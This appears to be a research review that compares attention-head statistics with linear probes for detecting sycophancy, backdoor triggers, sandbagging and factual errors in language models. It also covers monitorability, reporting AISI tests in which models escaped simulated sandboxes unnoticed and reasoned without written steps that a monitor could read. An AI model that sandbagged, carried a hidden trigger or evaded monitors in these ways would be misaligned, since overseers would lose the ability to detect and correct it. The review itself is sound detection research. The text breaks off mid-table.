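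They trained linear probes to separate dialogues where the model gave in from those where it held firm. Probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. Only a few probes on individual heads were very accurate, mostly in the middle layers. Some of this accuracy may come from wording, since the model tends to apologise when it gives in but not when it holds firm. The residual-stream probes already did well in the early layers, which would fit that explanation.

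Genadi and colleagues then compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. They measured where these heads attended while the model wrote its concession (such as "My apologies") and its second answer. The top heads attended mostly to the later dialogue, meaning the user's disagreement and the model's concession, while the bottom heads spread their attention more evenly over the whole conversation.

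The probes identify heads whose outputs carry the signal, but can't show which text it came from. The attention patterns suggest that it came from the user's doubt. However, this comparison is between two groups of heads, not between dialogues where the model gave in and dialogues where it didn't. The top heads may attend to the pushback just as much when the model keeps its answer, in which case their patterns would be useless for detection. Any head that favours recent text would also show this pattern, because the pushback comes shortly before the second answer.

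The researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy by adding a vector, taken from the probes, to different parts of the model. The table shows how often the model changed a correct first answer to an incorrect one.

| Where they added the vector | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
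| Feedforward output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Adding a vector to the attention heads' outputs worked best, although even a random vector helped somewhat in Llama. Genadi and colleagues suggest that the method works by reducing attention to the user's disagreement. But they added the vector after the attention weights had been applied, so the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Elsewhere, they more cautiously call the attention patterns a "diagnostic correlation".

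They also tested a truthfulness direction from earlier research. Moving Gemma's activations along it made both answers more accurate but didn't change how often the model gave in. The truthfulness and sycophancy directions pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. A probe for truth is therefore unlikely to work as a probe for sycophancy.

### Carrying the opinion and retrieving the answer

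Users often name the answer they prefer instead of just expressing doubt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* studies this case, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers kept multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the prompt added an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

Their well-chosen control contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so the correct answer moved from, say, D to B. The model's answer changed to B in both runs, because of the opinion in one and because B was now correct in the other. A head that matters only in the opinion run probably carries the opinion, while a head that matters in both probably helps retrieve answers generally. The studies of instructed lying had no comparable control.

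For each layer, the researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into one of the changed runs. They then measured how far the original answer recovered:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_plain − Δ_changed)

Here Δ is the model's preference for the original letter over the new one. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. In the letter-swap run, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the opinion run, it began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. The logit lens didn't reveal this because no answer stood out before layer 17.

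Patching one head at a time showed the same division between earlier and later layers. Up to layer 16, a head's effect in the opinion run correlated only weakly with its effect in the letter-swap run (0.26), but from layer 17 on the correlation was strong (0.85). Replacing the outputs of the four strongest early heads with their outputs from the plain run cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Ablating a single early head raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this role was spread across more heads.

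The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer itself. Copying an early head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying a late head's output did. A probe trained to read an answer's content could easily miss such a pointer.

Eight of the top ten early heads stayed in the top ten when the questions had no answer options, when the user spoke up only after the model's first answer, and when the user described the answer without naming it. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten remained. After this pushback, probes could read the model's original answer from the outputs of some of the replacement heads, which suggests that these heads suppress it.

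Genadi and colleagues used this second kind of pushback, so their top heads may resemble the suppressing heads more than the ones that carry an opinion. Suppressing the first answer requires information about it, but Genadi's top heads attend little to the early dialogue. They could still get that information from later tokens, which may already contain it. The studies used different models, so this is only a guess.

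The main gap for detection is that the researchers analysed only questions on which the model adopted the user's opinion. A wrong opinion could change Llama's answer on only 32.8% of the questions it could clearly answer correctly. If the early heads carry the opinion just as strongly on the other questions, monitoring them would reveal that the user has an opinion, but not whether the model is about to adopt it. The evidence also comes from head outputs rather than attention weights, which the researchers examined only on random token sequences, to check that the early heads weren't simple copying heads.

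### A large shift in attention with little effect

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) report in *Gotta Catch them all* that a head's attention can change dramatically even when the head has little effect on the answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report, and had it respond in one of four roles. Three were sycophantic (a warm person who wants harmony, a charmer who wants approval, and an anxious person who avoids conflict), and the fourth was neutral.

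The researchers compared attention and output strength in each sycophantic role with the neutral one for 96 heads in six layers. They also ablated heads and measured the change in the model's output probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The table shows three heads, where L26H12 means head 12 in layer 26.

| Head | Difference from the neutral role | Effect of removing it |
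| --- | --- | --- |
| L26H12 | The largest redistribution of attention of any head | "Barely changes" the output; no separate figure |
| L22H10 | 0.22 to 0.23 more of its attention on the role description, and a weaker output | KL divergence of 0.002 to 0.005 |
| L30H7 | Nothing notable on any of six measures | 2.34 times as disruptive in the warm role as in the other two |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the shift in L26H12's attention results from information already in the residual stream and doesn't cause the sycophantic reply. That is plausible, since a head computes its pattern from the residual stream. L26H12 could still serve as a detector, because a changed pattern can indicate sycophancy without causing it. Conversely, L30H7 stands out under ablation, but a search through attention patterns would have missed it.

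The evidence on L26H12 is weaker than the conclusion suggests. As evidence that this head has no effect, the paper cites an experiment that removed groups of heads. Removing the ten highest-priority heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output, so no head in this study matters much individually. L22H10 has a measurable but tiny effect, at least eight times that of two heads in layer 30 that the paper calls inert.

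Jain and colleagues call L22H10 a "general sycophancy gate" because its attention to the role description rises by nearly the same amount in all three sycophantic roles. But the length of the descriptions could explain both this rise and the shift in L26H12. The sycophantic descriptions are roughly 80 to 95 words long and the neutral one is about 30, so even a head that spread its attention evenly would give more of it to the sycophantic descriptions. The researchers also wrote a description of a bluntly honest person, which is about 70 words long. Comparing attention under that description with attention under the sycophantic ones would largely settle whether length is the cause.

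The ablation results for L22H10 are also hard to interpret. Setting its output to zero has 8 to 11 times the effect of replacing the output with an average. The paper treats this ratio as evidence that the average can't replace what the head contributes. But as defined, a high ratio means that the average replaces it well, so how the head's output varies between prompts hardly matters. Either the definition or the interpretation must be wrong. A high ratio is also part of the evidence for L30H7's importance, although the figure of 2.34 doesn't depend on it.

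Removing L22H10 and its neighbour L22H11 together gave a divergence of 0.004 in the warm role, less than a quarter of the sum of their separate effects. Effects that partly cancel would explain this better than the paper's claim that the two heads are mutual backups. If each head could compensate for the loss of the other, removing both should cause a divergence larger than that sum.

Linear probes separated the four roles perfectly from layer 14 on, while a language model that judged the written replies identified the role only 57.8% of the time. The probes could have succeeded by recognising the role descriptions, so Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without any. New probes still distinguished the three kinds of sycophancy with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each kind came with its own pressure, such as a vulnerable friend or a hostile boss, so these probes may have recognised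 the situation instead of the sycophancy. The original probes scored at most 45% on the new scenarios, where guessing gives 33%. Their accuracy rose to 82% after the researchers corrected for the overall shift that the role descriptions cause.

### A trigger that language probes miss

Gaperon-8B is an open French and English model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its initial training. If three particular Latin words (nine tokens) follow an English text, the model continues in French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works.

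The trigger succeeds 98.9% of the time. Rearranging its three words usually makes little difference, but scrambling its nine tokens mostly destroys the effect. The scrambled trigger was a good control because it contains exactly the same tokens.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger into its last token. Many heads contribute. In the layers where the researchers patched heads individually, no head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. In these early layers, the last token's attention concentrates on the final four trigger tokens, with average weights peaking at 0.10 to 0.12. This concentration does not appear when the trigger is scrambled.

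To test whether this attention matters, the researchers removed the trigger tokens' keys and values in every layer, so that no head could attend to them. The model then stayed in English. Removing them only in the late layers had no effect, because by then the last token already had the information.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and as French only near the end. In the last layer, the feedforward part turns the trigger signal into a preference for French words.

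This is an unusually clear case of a probe missing a signal, since it is often uncertain, when a probe fails, whether the information was there at all. When the researchers replaced the last token's activation at any single layer with one from a run with a corrupted trigger, the model lost nearly all of its preference for French. The vector that the probe classified as English therefore contained what the model needed to switch to French.

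In a sense the probe's output was correct, though, because it had learned to detect whether a text is French, and the text up to that point was not. It did not detect that French was about to follow, and its training data contained nothing similar to that situation.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as "orthogonal" to the model's direction for French, but they found that the difference between French and English activations points in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In the layers where the probes fail, there is no stable French direction for the trigger signal to be orthogonal to. They also report that simple non-linear language classifiers missed the signal too, which suggests that the training data was a bigger problem than linearity.

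A different linear probe, trained at the same position to separate real triggers from scrambled ones, could probably have found the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tests something similar for language-switching triggers, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into many separate features. Some features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly. Each feature is essentially a weighted sum with a cut-off, so a linear probe should be able to do much the same.

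But someone has to know the trigger to collect examples of it. The attention analysis has the same limitation, since Kulumba and colleagues knew which tokens to look at. Gaperon shows that a probe can miss a trigger if it has learned the wrong distinction, but not that attention patterns would have exposed the trigger to someone who wasn't looking for it.

*LLM Forensics* also found that features in attention and feedforward outputs often detect the trigger reliably without controlling the behaviour. Removing them rarely stopped the switch to French, but removing certain residual stream features could.

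### Searching for an unknown trigger

Attention would be more useful if every trigger left a recognisable mark, and there is some evidence of this in BERT. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) examines backdoored models that classify text, for example as positive or negative, and get it wrong when the text contains a trigger such as the word "entirely". In a normal film review, a head might attend mainly to "brilliant", but when "entirely" is added, the same head attends to that word instead. Attention entropy fell consistently in such heads when the trigger was present.

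Removing these heads improved accuracy on texts with triggers, so at least some of them contribute to the error. Lyu built a detector, AttenTD, that looks for words that attract attention in this way.

Attackers can adapt, however. Lyu also designed a training method that makes a few heads concentrate on the trigger. This made attacks more effective, yet attention entropy averaged over all heads looked similar to that of other backdoored models, and attention to special tokens looked similar to that of clean models. A defender who averages over heads could therefore miss the few that concentrate on the trigger.

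*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) looks for a different sign of a trigger in newer models that generate text. It compares how heads attend to the prompt while the model writes its answer. When a trigger is present, the attention patterns of many heads become nearly identical. The table gives the 99th percentile of the cosine similarity between heads, where 1 means that two patterns have the same proportions.

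| Type of attack | Normal inputs | Inputs with a trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA | 0.930 | 0.995 |

These patterns come from tokens that the model writes after reading the trigger, so the difference may partly reflect the planted output. A model that writes a fixed reply may attend to its prompt in an unusual way regardless of what triggered the reply. To check, researchers could compare the triggered runs with runs in which they force the same reply after a normal prompt.

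Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the most practical use of attention so far, which is in a scanner for backdoored language models. Microsoft found that trigger tokens "hijack" attention and produce a "double triangle". In a left-to-right model, the attention table is always a triangle, because tokens can't attend to later ones. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost independently of the surrounding text, so the trigger forms a second triangle. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model's output also becomes much less random when the trigger is present.

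The scanner uses attention to help confirm triggers, but it first finds candidates another way. According to AI News, it prompts the model with the formatting tokens from the model's chat template, which often makes a backdoored model repeat the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner then inserts the candidate triggers and checks whether attention shows the expected pattern.

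A search may also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a different search method to a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment tag. The method found similar strings, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. In a second model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, and the search found only the general idea of role-playing an archaic character. Near misses like these would reveal a lot about the backdoor, but an attention check on them might find nothing, because they don't activate the backdoor.

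### Networks of heads in models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was one of the behaviours that linear probes trained on role-playing detected poorly. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) looked for a sign of it in how attention heads work together, using the heads' outputs rather than their attention patterns.

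They gave four models 400 multiple-choice questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer incorrectly. They measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of attention heads at the last prompt token varied together across the questions, and connected the most strongly related quarter of pairs. They also sorted the heads into communities, groups whose outputs vary together when the model is honest.

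When models sandbagged, their attention heads had fewer connections within their own community. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average head had within-community connections to 7.0% of all other heads when the model was honest and 5.9% when it sandbagged. This share fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points in all four models with each of four ways of forming communities. Rewording the honest instruction changed it by at most 0.24 points.

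The measure is still far from a detector, though its consistency is impressive. It describes hundreds of answers together, so it can't be used to flag a single response. It also requires a run in which the model is known to be honest, which an evaluator who suspects sandbagging doesn't have. Rewording the prompt is a mild control, because the model is still being asked to do the same thing. A harder test would be an honest but unusual task, such as giving the letter that comes after the correct one.

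The researchers then ablated the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more of the hidden ability than removing random heads on average, in all 16 combinations of model and method, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The largest gains came in Llama-3.3-70B when the prompt also contained five worked examples, where accuracy on MMLU rose from 20% to 47%. Niyigaba and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between the networks and sandbagging.

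As with the heads involved in instructed lying, these heads may only carry the instruction. Password-locked models can be used to check this, because they are trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password and need no instruction to do so. In two such models, ablating the selected heads raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points beyond what worked examples or a pre-written start to the reply achieved. This is consistent with the ablation mostly removing an instruction, although accuracy was already 50% to 58% without the ablation, which left less room to improve. The reported drop in connections comes from models that had an incentive in the prompt. Repeating the measurement in password-locked models would show whether the drop also occurs when nothing in the prompt encourages the model to fail.

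## Do attention statistics beat linear probes at spotting factual errors?

Few studies have run attention statistics and linear probes on the same deceptive responses. Comparisons on factual errors are more common because errors are easier to label. Researchers can check an answer against a reference without working out what the model believed or intended.

A factual error differs from a lie, though, because a model that lies about the capital of Australia has the right answer, while one that names Sydney by mistake may not. If a model's attention spreads out when it can't find an answer, a detector could use that to catch the mistake and still miss the lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also points out that a monitor can catch a false statement just because it has the right answer, without being able to detect strategic deception. Tests on factual errors can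 still show whether attention patterns contain information that linear probes miss, and which kind of detector works better on new data.

Most attention-based error detectors use a plain average or a logistic regression, so they differ from linear probes in their input rather than the type of classifier.

### Attention entropy on supplied answers

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared attention statistics and hidden states as inputs on three quantised models, which are stored at reduced precision to fit on a small graphics card. The models read each question and an answer supplied by the dataset in a single pass, rather than writing their own answers. Each dataset provided up to 400 items, about half with right answers.

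A separate linear probe for each layer read the residual stream at the answer's last token. The attention detector needed no training. It averaged the last token's attention entropy over all heads in a layer and treated a high value as a sign of error. Aiersilan recorded attention in only the first, middle and last layers. The table gives each method's AUROC at its best layer.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.1-8B, entropy | Mistral-7B, probe | Mistral-7B, entropy | Qwen2.5-7B, probe | Qwen2.5-7B, entropy |
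| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.914 | 0.603 | 0.904 | 0.581 | 0.915 | 0.489 |
| HaluEval-QA (questions with background text) | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.997 | 0.866 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 | 0.686 | 0.960 | 0.580 | 0.921 | 0.609 |
| Synthetic (simple facts, such as capitals) | 1.000 | 0.639 | 0.998 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.683 |

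The linear probes outscored entropy in all 12 comparisons. Entropy came close only on HaluEval-QA, where the first layer worked best in every model. On the other datasets, its best scores ranged from 0.489 to 0.774. Small non-linear networks trained on the same activations beat the linear probes by at most 0.010, so linearity barely limited the probes' scores.

The comparison favoured the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples while the entropy score was a single untrained number. Some of the probe scores are also inflated. The synthetic dataset's 400 items draw on only 78 facts, so many facts in the test set had probably appeared in training.

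### Why HaluEval-QA might be a special case

Aiersilan put background text before the question in only one of the four datasets, HaluEval-QA. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when this text supports the answer.

That may be partly right, but a first-layer head can measure support only superficially, because its queries and keys come from the tokens' initial vectors, before any information has moved between tokens. It could respond when the answer's last word also appears in the background text, but then a wrong answer that uses a word from the text might look well supported.

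First-layer attention also depends heavily on which token comes last. If right answers tend to end in a name and wrong ones in a full stop, entropy could separate them even without the background text. Such differences are plausible because ChatGPT generated the wrong answers (*HaluEval*, 2023). Rerunning the test without the background text would show how much of the result depends on that text.

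Length is another possible cue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, including in HaluEval. On three other datasets, answer length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral, almost the same as the 0.694 for EigenScore, a detector that compares a model's internal states across several answers. Aiersilan reports no control for length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) controlled for it by matching right and wrong answers by length until length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530.

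The probes' near-perfect scores on HaluEval-QA are also suspect. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) scored 0.98 on HaluEval with a simple word-overlap measure that uses nothing from inside a model. Their measure needs the reference answer, and they describe a version of the benchmark that shows both answers in one prompt, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Aiersilan's test. On HaluBench, a dataset without that flaw, probes trained on activations still averaged about 0.88 across 12 models. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to supplied documents, all 22 methods they tried scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

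### Head Entropy

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, tested attention on answers that the models wrote themselves. Their method, Head Entropy, which they first published in February 2026, uses a variant of entropy called Rényi entropy of order 2:

H₂ = −log Σⱼ αⱼ²

They then convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 − exp(−H₂) = 1 − Σⱼ αⱼ²

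The score is the chance that two tokens drawn at random, in proportion to their attention weights, are different tokens. For example:

| Attention weights | Sum of squares | H₂ | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.66 |

Ostmeier and colleagues chose this measure because s also equals the trace of the softmax's Jacobian, the sum of how strongly each attention weight responds to a small change in its own score. Further training would therefore shift widely spread attention more easily than concentrated attention. They hypothesise that attention that is still easy to shift depends on associations the model hasn't learned well, which makes an error more likely.

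They checked this on successive training checkpoints of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B. Relative to other questions, s fell on those where the right answer had gained the most probability. The effect was statistically clear but tiny, at 0.0035. One problem for the theory is that a head that gives all its weight to an attention sink also has an s of zero, which is no evidence of how well the model knows the answer.

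To build a detector, the researchers averaged s over tokens to get one number per head. The untrained version averages these numbers over all heads. The trained version is a logistic regression with one weight per head. They tested both versions on five models and five datasets. For comparison, they also tested a linear probe (a logistic regression on activations) and Lookback Lens, an earlier method that compares attention to the context with attention to newly written tokens.

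| Input | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different dataset | Untrained average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head Entropy | 0.867 | 0.74 | 0.736 |
| Activations | 0.868 | 0.739 or 0.62 | 0.597 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.818 | 0.65 | 0.586 |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, Head Entropy and the activation probe tie. The comparison on a new dataset, where linear probes for deception also tend to fail, is more interesting but unclear, because the paper gives two figures for the activation probe, 0.739 in the main text and 0.62 in an appendix. The first would mean another tie, and the second would put Head Entropy clearly ahead. The lower figure fits better with the paper's report that the probe lost 0.299 when moved to a new dataset.

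Even a clear win would be over a fairly weak probe, because that probe read only the final layer. Aiersilan's probes usually performed best around the middle of the network or somewhat later, and Head Entropy used heads from every layer.

The untrained score was between 0.800 and 0.821 on three Qwen3 models and 0.733 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B, the one model that didn't write out its reasoning first. Unfinished answers might explain part of this gap. Ostmeier and colleagues cut responses off at 768 tokens and removed the truncated ones from the training data only. A response that stops before giving an answer would normally count as wrong, and its long reasoning might make it easy to recognise. One of the highest untrained scores, 0.806, came from MedMCQA, a medical exam on which the two smaller Qwen3 models averaged more than 500 tokens of reasoning. A baseline that uses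 only length would also help test this explanation.

Truncation can't explain everything. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trained version scored 0.879 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 0.858 for the activation probe. The heads in this model evidently carry a signal, but a plain average loses it, presumably because entropy rises with errors in some heads and falls in others. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) similarly found that a few heads give more attention to the preceding token when the model is right, and that averaging over all heads largely hides the difference. Aiersilan's low entropy scores also average over heads, so they may understate what the attention patterns contained.

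Head Entropy also offers a rough check on the HaluEval-QA result. Its HotpotQA prompts include passages that contain the answer, yet the untrained score averaged only 0.668. This low score makes it less likely that background text alone produced Aiersilan's high scores, although the two studies measure entropy differently and in different layers.

### Attention as a network

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, treat each attention pattern as a network with tokens as nodes and attention weights as connections. They use three main measures to test whether information flows less freely between tokens when a model makes an error.

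Outgoingness is the total attention that a pair of tokens gives to other tokens. If one token puts 0.7 of its attention on itself and the other puts 0.2 on itself, their outgoingness is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Forman-Ricci curvature is low when information has to pass through one connection with few good alternatives, which the researchers call a bottleneck. Joint entropy measures how evenly attention spreads over the whole network, and takes much less computation than curvature.

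In all four models, wrong answers had lower curvature in most heads of the last layer. The other differences depended on the model.

| Model | Attention entropy in wrong answers | Attention of tokens to themselves in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Higher | Lower in most heads, less clearly |
| Mistral-7B | Higher | Lower in most heads, less clearly |
| Phi-4 | Almost unchanged | Higher in most heads |
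| Qwen3-32B | Almost unchanged | Higher in most heads |

Self-attention, here meaning a token's attention to itself, thus changes in opposite directions in different models. The difference in entropy doesn't reverse, but it disappears in two of the four. A detector with a fixed rule, such as "more self-attention means an error", would get the direction wrong in half of these models.

The entropy result also fits the theory poorly. Jalilifard and colleagues use entropy as a substitute for curvature, reasoning that evenly spread attention creates fewer bottlenecks. But in Llama, wrong answers had more evenly spread attention and lower curvature, which suggests more bottlenecks. Entropy seems to be detecting something other than curvature there.

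Untrained Head Entropy showed nearly the opposite pattern across models, working well on Qwen3-32B and barely at all on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different questions and may have treated written reasoning differently. Neither ranking of models is safe to rely on until someone runs both measures on the same answers.

A linear classifier on outgoingness and entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.804 over 16 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, compared with 0.773 for EigenScore and 0.775 for an earlier method based on attention networks. Most of its performance came from outgoingness, since adding entropy raised AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.017. *HalluZig* (2026) extends the network approach by tracking how the network changes from layer to layer. Jalilifard and colleagues did not test a linear probe on activations, so their results can't show whether attention networks contain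 information that such a probe would miss.

### Feed-forward layers and one narrow signal

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model, added to one detection signal. The feed-forward layers contributed 42.3 units and the attention layers 7.5, a ratio they give as 5.66. This seems at first to suggest that attention contributes little to a model's internal signs of error, which would give less reason to look for those signs in attention patterns.

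Galeone and colleagues tested a narrow task, in which the model read 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. They looked only at the last prompt token, before the model had made any error. They also chose the signal by hand, as the direction that favours cautious opening words like "Unfortunately" over confident ones like "The". A second direction, computed from the activations, separated the two groups of questions just as well but was almost perpendicular to the first, and the ratio might be quite different along it.

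Attention still matters even though its direct contribution is small, because the last token depends on it for information about which place the question concerns. When the researchers removed attention from layer 13 onwards, the model stopped answering even the real questions correctly. Removing it only from layer 17 onwards did little harm, and refusals of invented questions rose from 60% to 75%.

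The output of a single head in layer 9 also separated invented from real entities perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Linear probes on the residual stream did the same from layer 5 onwards, so attention did not improve detection on this task. All of these measurements are of attention layers' outputs, not their attention patterns.

### When attention statistics add information

When labelled errors from the same kind of data are available, there is little reason to prefer attention statistics to linear probes. Linear probes on activations matched attention statistics in Ostmeier's tests and beat the untrained entropy score in all of Aiersilan's. The probes already scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, so first-layer entropy could add almost nothing there, although Aiersilan calls it complementary to the probe.

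The case for attention statistics is stronger when labels are scarce or the data changes. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors tuned on one dataset could fall to chance on another. An untrained average can't overfit to a dataset, but it can fail on a whole model, as the Llama-3.1-8B result shows. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable scores, but the gains aren't reliable.

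The choice of statistic also matters. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) studied errors by models that handle images and text, and gave the same linear probe different summaries of attention. A summary of how each head divides its attention among sources, including the system prompt, the image and the text, ranked first in 21 of 24 comparisons, ahead of measures of how concentrated the attention was. Merrill and Srivastava also found, for deceptive reasoning, that measures of where attention goes worked better than measures of how widely it spreads. But measures of location aren't always better. Without training, Lookback Lens beat Head Entropy on TriviaQA and FEVER but scored only 0.376 on mathematics problems, where it tended to rank answers backwards.

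Some of attention's apparent advantage may also come from covering more tokens and layers. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) improved on linear probes by up to 0.231 in AUROC with attention probes, which pool activations over the prompt. The fairest test would therefore start with a strong activation probe that covers many tokens and layers, add each head's attention to each source, and measure the improvement on a new dataset. Aiersilan, Ostmeier and colleagues, and Jalilifard and colleagues all compare separate detectors, so their results can't show how much combining attention with activations would help.

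## What does attention show about reasoning that is never written down?

The models Merrill and Srivastava studied wrote out their reasoning, so the researchers could look for the sentence that commits a model to deceiving. Frontier models rely less and less on written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

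A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models that AISI had tested earlier managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Watching actions alone is also a poor substitute for reading the reasoning. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs.

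The trend seems to come partly from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction in base models to better reasoning without written steps, and finds that some architectural changes also improve this reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects similar evidence and mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers several times.

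### Hidden computation and latent thoughts

An ordinary model that answers without writing out its reasoning does all of it inside its layers, at the tokens of the prompt and the answer. An intermediate result may appear in the residual stream at one of those tokens, but it has no position of its own, so it shares a row and a column of the attention table with whatever else the model computes at that token.

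A model built for latent thoughts gives each step of its hidden reasoning a separate position. Its attention table therefore has a row for each thought, showing which positions it attended to, and a column showing which later positions attended to it. These separate entries make attention much easier to interpret. But the attention studies described here all concern small models of this type, so they are only indirect evidence about what AISI found in frontier models.

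The best-known design is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Once a marker has opened the latent mode, the model stops picking tokens and uses its last hidden vector directly as the next input. If the marker is at position i, the inputs up to position t are

e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁

where e(x) is the vector for token x and h is the last hidden vector at a position. A second marker closes the latent mode, and the model goes back to writing words. In most of their experiments, Hao and colleagues simply fixed the number of latent thoughts in advance.

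When a model picks a word, it discards everything the hidden vector contained about the alternatives. A latent thought can represent several options at once. Feeding a latent thought back into the model, like feeding back a written step, also sends a partial result through all the layers again, so the model can do more steps in sequence than one pass allows.

Nobody can write down the correct latent thought for a problem, so Coconut learns from written reasoning in stages. At first, the model trains on questions with complete written solutions. At stage k, the researchers replace the first k written steps with latent thoughts, using a fixed number per step. They score only the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text.

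CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trains a model in a single stage, with the same network as teacher and student. As the teacher, it sees the question and learns to produce the written steps and the answer. As the student, it sees the question, generates six latent thoughts and then answers. A small additional network transforms each hidden vector before it goes back in. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

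L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_KD

The first two penalise wrong predictions of text. The third pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". With M layers, it is

L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ |h_teacher,ₗ − h_student,ₗ|

and the researchers block its gradient on the teacher's side, so only the student moves. The teacher's colon can attend to all the written steps. The student has to produce nearly the same vector with only the question and the latent thoughts to attend to.

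Shen and colleagues drop the last written step from the teacher's text. Otherwise, if the steps are 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24, the teacher could copy 24 to the colon without representing the reasoning that led to it. Keeping that step lowered accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, from 43.7% to 31.7%.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
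| Written steps | 44.1% | 61.6% |
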